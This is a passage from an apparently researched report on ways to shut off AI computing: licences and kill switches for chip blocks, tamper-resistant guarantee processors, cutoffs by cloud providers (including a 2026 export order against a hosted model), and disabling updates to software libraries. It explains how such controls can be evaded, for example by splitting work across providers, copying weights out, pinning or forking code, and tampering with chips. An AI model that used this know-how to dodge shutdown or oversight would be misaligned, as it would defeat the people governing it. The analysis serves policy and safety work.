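To get an allowance, each block generates a nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them, usually through the owner, to whoever authorises its use. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce, the chip passes the licences back to the right blocks, and each block checks its own. Each licence works only for its own nonce, so the blocks don't need to keep a record of past licences. Switching the chip off wipes any reserve the owner has loaded.

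The public key for checking licences is built into the chip's circuitry, so the chip contains no secret for an attacker to extract, and the maker cannot change the key later with a firmware release. The authoriser therefore has more secure control over the kill switch than the regulator has under the 2024 design, provided that nobody tampers with the chip's design or manufacture. To detect unauthorised changes, Petrie proposes auditing the final layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

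Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each block, of which the signature-checking circuit needs about 36,000 (9,000 logic gates at four transistors each). Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Nonces are also very unlikely to repeat. With 128 random bits, Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10<sup>-25</sup>. The inputs listed for that total include 1,000 blocks per chip and give only 3.65 trillion nonces. Reaching 36 trillion takes 10,000 blocks per chip, but the chance of a match is negligible in both cases.

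To unlock 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each by physical means, an attacker would have to make 100 million separate alterations. At one a second, day and night, that would take more than three years. Each alteration also risks breaking the essential circuit beside it. If 999 in every 1,000 alterations caused no damage, the chance of altering all 10,000 blocks on a chip without damage would be 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about one in 22,000.

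That last figure assumes that a single broken block ruins the chip. The paper says in one place that an attacker would have to get past every block, and in another that disabling the majority would be enough. The difference matters because manufacturers often sell chips with a few defective sections switched off. An attacker who could work around damaged blocks in the same way would not need to succeed on every block, though the work would still be enormous.

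Copies of a block do not protect against a mistake in its design. If the circuit accepts a licence that it should reject, all 10,000 copies accept it, so an attacker who finds the flaw once can unlock every chip. A stolen authorisation key would have the same effect. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys and mixing several types of block, so that no single discovery defeats them all.

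One type replaces the random number with a counter, in case the random-number generator is faulty. A counter for daily licences over five years needs about 2,000 permanent bits. The designer of a new chip can include that many, so a shortage of memory need not force licences to last 18 days.

Another type uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must contain 50 of them, selected by the nonce. Even if the owner received 100 licences over five years, they would have seen at most 5,000 bits, half the total. To forge the next licence, they would typically know 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, possible combinations. With a one-second delay between attempts, trying them all would take roughly a year.

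The scheme would also require more licences than Petrie's firmware version. Two licences a day for each of 10,000 blocks on a million chips would require about 230,000 signatures a second. Computers could produce that many, but no human key holder could review each one. Petrie estimates that about 10 kilobytes of data would leave each chip per renewal, whereas 10,000 nonces of 128 bits would total 160 kilobytes. Even the smaller amount may worry operators of isolated data centres, because random numbers look like encrypted data and a guard could not easily tell whether anything else was leaving with them.

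### Why new hardware takes years

Security blocks are circuits, so an update cannot add them to a finished chip. In a 2024 paper, Petrie expected a hardware version in two to four years. Ansari notes that CNAS allowed another four years after development for enough of the chips to come into use.

The stock of chips without the switch would keep growing in the meantime. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that pace held and development began in January 2027, the computing power of chips without the switch would grow about fivefold by January 2029, or 28-fold by January 2031. If every new chip had the switch from then on, the older chips' share of total computing power would halve every ten months and fall to a sixteenth after 40 months, though those chips would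 remain until they wore out.

Rohlf argues that a mechanism gives no protection unless every chip powerful enough to fall under the export controls has it, since an adversary will choose whichever chips are easiest to use. This is too strong if the goal is to restrain the largest training runs, which will need more and more of the newest hardware. But if some fixed amount of computing is enough to do harm, the claim is about right, because older chips without the mechanism would already supply it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which favours hardware licences, accepts that a significant fraction of the world's computing would be outside any such regime during the transition.

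The usual proposal is to introduce the mechanisms in stages. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security delay some requirements, because location checks could use functions that advanced chips already have, while other mechanisms may take years of research. Petrie likewise meant the firmware version to be a first step, using the same licence format as later hardware. The 2025 design makes this harder because each block must first produce a nonce, so an owner can no longer just email a list of device numbers. The legal powers and approval process could still carry over to later hardware, and may take as long to establish as the chips take to design.

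### Slower chips and changeable rules

Both of Petrie's designs leave a chip either working or stopped. A January 2024 assessment by Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND, an American research organisation, had described a scheme that would slow the chip instead. According to O'Gara and colleagues, whose report Kulp co-led, the scheme combined licences, meters and a throttle that took effect when the licence ran out. Ansari reports that an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. A million throttled chips would then have the power of 10,000 normal ones, but each could still sign reports and accept a new licence.

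The choice of meter would determine whom the limit affects. A limit on data passing between chips would mainly restrict training spread over many processors, and a researcher using a single chip might never reach it. A limit on clock cycles would affect all users alike. This suited Petrie, who wanted only to enable or disable chips and needed a quantity that every chip can count.

RAND judged that the H100 already had much of the groundwork in place, although according to Ansari's summary, the usage counters would need extra logic to enforce the licence's limit. The later report by O'Gara and colleagues is more tentative. It calls research on licensing AI hardware "nascent" and leaves open what to meter, how much each licence should allow, whether existing secure boot is strong enough, and how to verify licences on hundreds of thousands of chips.

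*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues for finer control than a kill switch for the whole chip. A kill switch, whoever holds it, would interrupt every other workload on the system, and many threats do not require a complete halt. The paper also points out that earlier proposals guard against people who should not have the chip but neglect the possibility that the threat is an AI model running on a legitimately owned chip.

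Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, go furthest in this direction. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which can inspect everything that passes between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor's firmware can enforce rules, and the 2024 memo's examples include a cap on the size of a training run and a requirement to hold a valid licence for computations within a certain range of sizes. With the licence requirement, a licensing halt could stop the largest jobs without affecting a hospital's or a student's work.

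The rules can also change after the chip is sold. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* describes periodic updates to the firmware that enforces the rules, which several parties would have to sign. If the old firmware expired without renewal, an owner would have to accept new rules to keep using the chip, as in CNAS's design. But if the rules blocked only some computations, users could try to evade them by disguising their work, as with any partial restriction.

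Ansari compares the physical security of the two hardware designs. Petrie's design gives an attacker thousands of blocks to target instead of one, but the blocks are exposed across the surface of the chip with no common barrier around them. A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose. Nobody has published how much passing all the chip's traffic through that processor would slow the chip. Ansari nevertheless favours the enclosed design for international agreements, and adapted versions of today's counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

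The memo's standard is that no technically viable method, including sophisticated physical tampering, should bypass the check without permanently destroying the device. The memo considers putting nanothermite, an incendiary material, inside the enclosure to destroy it. An attacker might cut the power to the tamper sensors, so one option is a fail-safe that triggers the destruction when power is lost. The device would then need its own electricity even during shipping, and a flat battery could destroy a lawful owner's chip.

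The memo expressed the hope that a consolidated research effort would produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned further studies. One of them, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers retrofitted hardware and firmware or software changes as well as new chips. In April 2026 Ansari still graded flexHEG as "requires R&D", and quoted its designers as saying that early versions might have to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules.

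Ansari would also accept a lower standard, in which tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, much as international nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. Such a chip would be easier to build than one nobody can break into. But inspectors would again need access to the building, which a government can arrange for a declared data centre but not for chips it has lost track of.

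## Cutting off computing at the cloud provider

Many of these problems do not arise with chips in a commercial cloud, because the provider can end a customer's rental and stop their machines by changing settings in its own control plane. The customer does not have to install an update, so they cannot prevent the shutdown by refusing one.

Suppose cloud companies hold 700,000 of the million chips in the earlier example. If all the companies obeyed an order to stop, those chips could be idle within hours, and nobody would need a signing key. The chips would still work, though. Unlike a disabling update, which stops a chip for everybody, a cut-off only keeps a particular customer from using it, and that customer can try to rent another chip elsewhere.

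### The control plane's tools

The provider's options range from mild to severe. The speeds below are typical, but no provider guarantees them, and they exclude the time people need to decide.

| Tool | Effect on work already under way | Usual speed once the provider acts |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Continues until it next needs to identify itself | Minutes, or hours if a program holds a temporary pass |
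| Block the account | May continue, but the customer can no longer manage it | Minutes |
| Reduce allocated computing | Loses some of its machines, or cannot get more | Minutes |
| Stop the machines | Ends | Seconds to minutes |
| Withdraw a hosted model | Requests to that model fail, for some or all customers | Minutes to hours |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that people and programs use to identify themselves to the cloud. Revoking them may not stop a training run immediately, because a running program needs them only to fetch data or save results. It could compute for another hour before failing. Blocking the account usually shuts the customer out of stored files as well.

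Reducing a customer's allocation is useful when the concern is the size of a job. A company cut from 10,000 chips to 500 could keep its ordinary services running but could not train a very large model. Providers also routinely stop customers' machines outright, because they sell spare capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back with a few minutes' notice or less.

A hosted model runs on the developer's or cloud provider's machines, and customers use it over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that these customers send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Running the model requires both its weights and its architecture, so customers cannot run it themselves once the host withdraws it.

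### What a stopped training run loses

Machines often fail during training runs that last weeks, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a file with the model's current weights and whatever else the program needs to continue. After a stop, the run resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. With 10,000 chips and a checkpoint every hour, an unannounced stop loses 5,000 chip-hours on average and 10,000 at worst. A thirty-day run on those chips takes 7.2 million chip-hours, so the average loss is less than 0.1% of the work.

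A developer whose computing is cut off loses little except time, as long as it can still reach its checkpoints. Files on a machine's temporary disk are usually lost when the provider shuts the machine down, and blocking the developer's account cuts off access to files in the provider's storage. A developer with no copy elsewhere might have to start again. If the authority leaves the storage open, the developer can move its checkpoints to another provider and carry on, so the cutoff may cause only a short delay.

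### What the provider has to know first

All of these tools act on accounts, so the provider has to work out which accounts an order covers. It typically knows the customer's name, payment method and billing address, and the network addresses from which people log in. These details may not show who is using the service, because the named customer may be a reseller or a shell company, and thousands of employees and automated programs may share one company's account.

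*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that computing providers should keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. At the time, the United States was only beginning to introduce the record-keeping. The paper treats customers' privacy and confidentiality as a critical difficulty for verification and enforcement.

Providers measure precisely how much computing each customer rents. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would take 11.6 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible ceiling for a training run. At 40% of full speed, they would take 29 days. A provider can tell from its billing records alone that a customer who rented these chips for one week stayed under the ceiling, and that one who rented them for six weeks may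 have crossed it.

The provider cannot tell from the records what the chips were calculating. Thousands of chips exchanging data in regular bursts suggest a training run, but a large weather simulation also synchronizes many processors, and a customer can divide a project into jobs that each look ordinary. Inspecting the job itself would help, but a customer can prevent this by using confidential computing. The provider's staff would still see the number of chips, the hours and the volume of traffic. That information could justify asking the customer about a job, but it is weak grounds for stopping the job without asking first.

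### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI developer, found in June 2026 that even a simple fact about users can be impossible to check in time. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a few partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took their findings to the government on the evening of 11 June.

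Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that, in the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

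The restriction did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic's executives were also disputing the decision with officials, which may account for some of the delay.

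The government's statements confirm that it imposed the restriction. When Lutnick lifted it on 30 June, he wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

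The evidence that officials wanted the models withdrawn from everybody is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull its latest model. A source at the company said a 1 pm call gave Anthropic ninety minutes to take both models down. If these accounts are right, the nationality rule indirectly achieved what officials had first asked for.

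One company's decision removed Fable from several clouds at once. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) lists services from Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub among those that lost it, and reports that running sessions began to fail. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check internal tools, customer workflows and code-management systems for uses of the model, and warned that some software adopts the newest model automatically. Customers could still switch to Anthropic's other models, but more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

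Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A provider can apply such a list much more easily than a nationality rule, because it can match the list to accounts without checking passports. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after being unavailable for more than 18 days. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a test in which Fable worked on Amazon's cloud that day.

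The order concerned access to finished models with known names. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast a hosted model can become unavailable, but poor evidence of how fast providers could find and stop somebody's training run.

### Nayara Energy, July 2025

A provider may also cut off a customer without a direct order. On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Four days later, Microsoft halted its services to Nayara, according to unnamed sources cited in *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (Verma, 2025). Employees' Outlook email and Teams accounts stopped working. Nayara complained that it had received no notice and could not reach its own data, though it had paid for its licences in full.

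Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for temporary email and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara argued neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. Microsoft had restored the services by the hearing on 30 July, so the interruption lasted about eight days at most. According to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return to court if the problem recurred. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

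Microsoft reportedly acted to comply with the sanctions, so a European measure interrupted an Indian company's email through an American supplier. The practical damage is harder to judge. Nayara's refinery reduced its output in those weeks, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case involved office software and is not known to have stopped any AI work. But a similar block on an AI developer's account could cut the developer off from its checkpoints, much as Nayara lost access to its files.

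### Computing beyond the provider's reach

Banks, universities and government laboratories that run their own chips have no outside provider to cut them off. Neither do AI companies with their own data centres or cloud companies training their own models. Only the operator could cut off the computing, and it would be shutting down its own work. Smuggled chips are even harder to reach.

A government can pressure a foreign cloud company that does business in its territory, but has much less influence over one that does not. The Fable case suggests that users who are cut off might easily find a substitute. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities from Amazon's report and found that several could identify them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the restriction did not take this ability away from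 anyone who could use Kimi K2.7.

Customers can also spread their work across several providers. A customer who rented 2,500 H100s from each of four providers for 29 days, and ran them at 40% of full speed, would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total, but each provider would see only a quarter of them. The providers would have to compare records to notice, and accounts under different names might not match. Splitting a single training run across providers is slow, because its chips must exchange data constantly and links between clouds are much slower than those inside a data centre. Small experiments and copies of a finished model are easy to split, and if one of the four providers cut the customer off, three quarters of that work would continue.

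A cut-off also comes too late for weights that have already left the cloud. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. A customer who had trained such a model on rented machines could copy it out many times in the four and a half hours that Fable took to disappear. Even if the provider then closed the account and deleted its own copy, the customer could still run the model on any large enough set of machines.

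Fable's users never had the weights, so they could not do this. They could, however, keep the answers they had received. Harvard Law Review describes a technique called distillation, in which a group puts a huge number of questions to one model and trains another on the replies. Withdrawing the first model would not affect a second one already trained this way.

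## Disabling research code through package updates

A developer who takes a model off the cloud still needs software to run or retrain it, and other people write most of that software. A training program might contain a few thousand lines of a laboratory's own code, but it relies on PyTorch for the mathematics, on smaller libraries to load data and save checkpoints, and on CUDA to use the chip. An authority could try to stop AI research by having somebody change these shared libraries. Publishing the change could take only minutes, but software has no equivalent of the rollback counter, so users could keep running the old version indefinitely.

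### From maintainer to user

A dependency is a library that a program needs, and most dependencies have dependencies of their own. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*, Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues (2023) worked out what an installer would fetch for each of nearly 700,000 packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript code, and found an average of 168 dependencies. Most AI code is in Python and comes from PyPI. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) summarises work by Tan and others, who found that many projects around PyTorch and TensorFlow, another AI library, rely on a small set of critical packages.

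A maintainer releases a new version of a library by uploading it to the repository under a new version number. The upload changes nothing on users' machines until someone runs an installer, which reads the project's list of requirements, chooses a version of each library and downloads it. A program that is already running keeps using its current version.

The wording of each requirement determines which version the installer chooses. A floating requirement accepts a range of versions, and the installer normally takes the newest. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) gives the example of the npm requirement "^1.2.0", which accepts versions from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. A pinned requirement accepts one exact version. A lock file pins every dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies, and can record each file's hash so that the installer rejects any file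 that has changed.

### What an authority could order

An authority could give orders to the maintainers of a library, to the repository that distributes it, or to both.

| Order | Who could carry it out | Effect on new installations | Effect on copies already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a version that will not run | Maintainers | Stops projects that accept the newest version | None |
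| Withdraw old versions | Maintainers or repository | Stops projects that ask for one of those versions | None |
| Delete the project | Maintainers or repository | Stops every project that downloads it from there | None |
| Add a licence check when the program runs | Maintainers | Stops users without a licence | Stops copies that contain the check, once their licence lapses |

A repository can remove a package without its maintainer's help. npm's *Incident report* (2018) describes how staff removed a user by mistake and blocked all 102 of that person's packages, which disrupted many other people's installations. Publishing a changed version, however, requires somebody to write it and upload it under the project's name. The volunteers who maintain a library might resign rather than do this, and some may live outside the authority's jurisdiction.

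The licence check resembles the expiring licence for chips, and it is the only one of the four that could stop a program after installation. It is much weaker than the chip version. Petrie's firmware design relies on secure boot to reject altered code, whereas anyone with the source code of an open library can delete the check and rebuild the library.

### Two laboratories on a Monday morning

Suppose a legal order requires the maintainers of a major library to publish version 3.5, which is identical to version 3.4 except that it displays a notice and ends any program that loads it.

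The first laboratory accepts the newest version and reinstalls all its libraries for each job. A researcher starts a job at half past nine, the installer fetches 3.5, and the job ends within seconds. A training run that began on Sunday continues, because 3.4 is already in the machines' memory. If that run crashes on Tuesday and restarts with a fresh installation, it stops too. But by then somebody has probably read the notice and changed the requirement to exactly 3.4, which takes one line. If the repository has withdrawn 3.4, the laboratory has to find a copy on one of its own machines or from somebody else.

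Months ago, the second laboratory made a lock file that names version 3.4 and its hash. Its machines download packages only from a private mirror, a server inside the laboratory that stores copies of the packages its engineers have approved, so nothing changes there on Monday. The staff either hear about version 3.5 from the news or find out at their next planned upgrade and decide against it.

Pinning and mirroring protect against different orders. A laboratory that pinned 3.4 but had no mirror would be safe from 3.5, but its next fresh installation would fail if the repository withdrew 3.4. A mirror that automatically copied each new release would pass 3.5 on to any project with a floating requirement.

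The biggest AI developers probably resemble the second laboratory, because they must reproduce their results and guard against malicious packages. An installer cannot distinguish a disabling release from sabotage, so following ordinary security advice also protects against a government order. He and colleagues cite a survey of 17 experts and 134 developers that ranked pinning among the three best safeguards for its cost. The order would mostly stop students and small teams, and only until they changed a line of code.

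### How fast projects take up new versions

Fresh npm installations usually pick up package updates immediately, which seems to favour the authority. Pinckney and colleagues built a tool that reconstructs what npm would have installed on any past date, and used it to follow 888,294 cases in which one package depended, directly or indirectly, on another that had just released an update. In 90.09% of cases, a fresh installation would have picked up the new version immediately. In another 9.01%, somebody first had to change a version requirement. Most of these blocked updates cleared within a day, largely because the same people often maintain both packages.

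The sample included only packages that had been up to date just before the release, which biases the results towards fast take-up. Among packages generally, the team found that 63% had at least a quarter of their dependencies out of date.

In *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages*, Rahman, Zahan and colleagues (2024) counted the days on which a package's requirements would have installed an outdated version of a dependency. The mean was 109 days on PyPI, 166 on Cargo (the repository for Rust) and 582 on npm. These are totals over the whole time that one package depended on another, so PyPI packages would usually accept each new version fairly soon, rather than after 109 days.

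Both studies calculate what a new installation would receive, so they don't count machines on which nobody reinstalls anything. They also mostly concern libraries, which have a reason to keep their requirements loose. He and colleagues explain that an npm library cannot pass its lock file on to the programs that use it, while a finished program can lock all its dependencies. A laboratory's training code is a finished program in this sense. The closest evidence comes from Kula and others, who found outdated dependencies in 81.5% of 4,600 software projects on GitHub, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024).

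People are slow to install updates even when the updates would help them. Rahman and colleagues found that PyPI packages that kept a dependency with a known security flaw after a fixed version came out were exposed for an average of 436 days. They also cite a report that people were still downloading flawed versions of Log4j, a widely used logging library, three million times in a week, two years after the flaw became public. People would have much less reason to install a release that stops their program.

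Developers are also becoming less likely to accept new versions automatically. He et al. found that npm developers had been moving towards pinning since about 2020, after years of moving away from it. But a developer who pins ten direct dependencies and nothing else still receives whatever those ten fetch, and in projects with 498 or more dependencies, pinning only the direct ones could increase exposure to a malicious release. An authority could exploit this by ordering a change to an obscure library on which thousands of projects indirectly depend. The change would also break a lot of unrelated software, and projects with a complete lock file would still not receive it.

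### Left-pad, colors and node-ipc

Three incidents on npm show what happens when a maintainer removes or breaks a widely used package. None involved a government or an AI library.

| Incident | What the maintainer did | Known reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, March 2016 | Removed 273 packages | "Many thousands" of projects | 2.5 hours |
| colors, January 2022 | Published a version that printed gibberish endlessly | 18,971 direct dependents and at least 42,000 indirect ones | About three days until npm had removed the bad versions |
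| node-ipc, early March 2022 | Published a version that overwrote files in Russia and Belarus | Over a million downloads a week for all versions; few of the destructive one | Less than a day |
| node-ipc, mid-March 2022 | Published a version that put a protest note on users' desktops | Large projects, including Vue's command-line tool and the Unity game engine | A day for Unity |

The left-pad case began as a dispute over the name of another package. *kik, left-pad, and npm*, npm's account of the incident, says that left-pad's author removed all his packages and that hundreds of installations a minute then began to fail. Another programmer published a working replacement within ten minutes, but numbered it 1.0.0. Many installations still failed because a package deep in their dependencies required exactly version 0.0.3. Pinning the version did not help these users because they had no copy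 of their own. npm eventually restored 0.0.3 from a backup, which it had never done before, and announced that it would make such removals harder.

The colors maintainer sabotaged a second package, faker, at around the same time. *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022), on the programming blog research!rsc, explains that new installations of tools such as Amazon's aws-cdk broke as soon as the bad version of colors appeared, because npm installed the newest version that a tool's requirements allowed. The aws-cdk developers fixed their tool by pinning colors to a fixed version. FOSSA, a software company, advised other users to go back to version 1.4.0 or switch to a copy maintained by someone else. The number of dependents shows how many packages the sabotage could have reached. CNCF TAG Security's *npm Libraries ‘colors’ and ‘faker’ Sabotaged in Protest by their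 Maintainer* describes the number of users affected as large but unknown.

The maintainer of node-ipc added destructive code to the package to protest the invasion of Ukraine. The code looked up each user's location from their network address and acted only in two countries, so a release can target users by location, at least roughly. According to Snyk's *Alert* (2022), the two destructive versions were available for less than 24 hours. They also belonged to a newer series that the big projects had not adopted, and a report carried by JavaScript Weekly concluded that few people had downloaded them. The later protest note spread further because the maintainer added it to the older, stable series. A disabling release would have to cover every series still in use, or it would miss cautious users who stay on older ones.

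A government order would probably cause a longer disruption than these incidents, in which npm helped users recover by restoring left-pad and deleting the bad versions of colors. Under an order, npm would have to block replacements, and users would need to get them from another server. But they would have more warning than the users of colors had, since a legal order to a volunteer project would be hard to keep secret.

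### Copies, forks and CUDA

Setting up another server is not difficult. Pinckney and colleagues copied the code of almost every version of every package on npm, about 19 terabytes compressed. A ten-gigabit connection could transfer that much in a little over four hours. The npm tool lets users choose a different repository to download from, and the team used this option to connect the tool to an intermediary server that hid every version released after a chosen date. Anyone with a similar server could install packages as they stood the day before a disabling release.

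Ordinary open-source licences also let people keep using and modifying older versions. PyTorch's licence permits modified copies, called forks, and a maintainer who adds a block to version 3.5 cannot revoke the permission granted with version 3.4. To prevent this, an authority would have to make it illegal to distribute or use the old code, and then find the people doing so.

If a library's original maintainers stop work, whoever depends on a fork of it must fix security flaws and adapt the code to new chips. A copy of PyTorch that nobody updated would work as well as ever at first but would be noticeably worse after a few years. This slow decline may be the most that an authority could achieve against a well-prepared laboratory.

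CUDA is a stronger control point because Nvidia owns it and keeps much of its source code secret. The authority would need to instruct only one company instead of a scattered group of volunteers. A user could remove a licence check only by altering compiled code, and could not lawfully publish the altered version. New generations of Nvidia chips also generally need new versions of CUDA, so a laboratory that refused to update would have trouble using newer chips.

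This control applies mainly to future machines. The CUDA files already on a laboratory's disks would keep working with its current chips, and Nvidia could not delete them. A laboratory could also switch to chips from AMD, whose equivalent software is largely open source, but it would have to adapt its programs and find enough chips.

### When AI systems can rewrite the code

AI may be shortening the time needed to rewrite a large program, which used to be so long that owners of closed software could rely on the effort to discourage it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used Anthropic's Claude to convert it to another programming language. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for mistakes in it, and after 11 days the new version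 passed all of Bun's tests.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Such estimates tend to be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a conventional rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 or more, as developers keep adding features to the old version.

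Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, so outside evidence matters. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined a copy of Anthropic's coding tool in July, found the rewritten Bun inside it. The program therefore works well enough for wide use, but it took longer than 11 days to reach that point. The conversion began on 3 May, and the first release of the coding tool with the rewritten Bun came out 45 days later, on 17 June. Sumner also lists 19 faults that the conversion introduced, all of which have since been repaired.

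AI systems change little about the first response to a disabling release of an open library, because a programmer can already delete a licence check without help. Over the following years, however, if AI systems can do most of the repairs and adapt the code to new chips, a small group could maintain a fork that would once have needed a large team. The authority would then gain little from the slow decline of old copies.

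Bun's conversion is only weak evidence that an AI system could replace CUDA, which is a harder problem. Sumner had Bun's complete source code and a test suite with more than a million checks, which worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Somebody replacing a closed library could read its public documentation and observe what it does, but would have to write the tests as well as the code. The replacement would also need to be nearly as fast as the original, since a correct library that ran at a tenth of the speed would make a large training run ten times as expensive.

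The tool might also be unavailable. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew from all users in June after the government's order. A laboratory that lost its software and access to hosted models in the same week would need a model it could run itself.

### Copies of code and knowledge of a method

If an authority somehow removed every copy of PyTorch, researchers would still know how to train a neural network: run examples through it, measure the error, work out how much each weight contributed, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. Textbooks explain the mathematics, and a competent student can write a small working version in a few hundred lines of code. PyTorch provides speed and thousands of tested operations, so losing it would slow the field, perhaps greatly for a university group and less for a company with its own software engineers.

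*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* considers a scenario in which a typical way of developing AI turns out to be dangerous. Developers could use that method with many different libraries. Disabling one library would interrupt its harmless users along with the dangerous ones, and anyone who understood the method could start again with another. To suppress the method itself, an authority would have to restrict what researchers publish and tell each other, and in the United States it would face the argument that code is protected speech.

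A method that only one laboratory knows is easier to contain, but a package update would not help contain it either. The code is on the laboratory's own machines and has never been in a public repository, so the authority would have to deal with the laboratory directly.

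## Which United States laws could require it

A laboratory, chip maker or cloud company that does not want to switch anything off will ask which law obliges it to. The government could separately require companies to build a disabling mechanism into new products, to install one on products they have already sold, or to use one against particular machines. A law that only required companies to build the mechanism into new products would not authorize the government to order its use, and an order to use it could not be carried out on machines that lack it.

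No US law or published bill appears to impose all three requirements on AI chips, but one pending bill would impose them on AI models that companies run as an online service.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Build it into new products | Install it on products already sold | Use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence conditions | In force | Possible for exported chips, but no known example | Only if the owner needs a new licence | Possible as a licence condition |
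| Commerce Department rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | No | No, unless the department makes it a licence condition | Can end service to some customers, but the chips keep working |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the annual defence bill | Tracking only, in the June text | No | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House only | No | No | Could restrict rentals |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Yes, for hosted models | Yes, for hosted models | Yes, by an order to the company |

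### Conditions on an export licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the existing law that best fits the first demand. Exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse. The Bureau could presumably approve a shipment on the condition that every chip has a licence check like Petrie's loaded before it leaves the factory. A maker that rejected the condition would lose the sale.

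The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) helps to explain why export licensing is a convenient place to impose a requirement. The office estimates what bills would cost and identifies mandates, which are new duties on companies or on state and local governments. The Chip Security Act would make exporters add tracking to their chips or supply chains. The office did not count this as a mandate, because an exporter has no presumption that the Bureau will approve its application. On this reasoning, a further requirement for getting or keeping a licence is a condition of a permission that the government never had to give.

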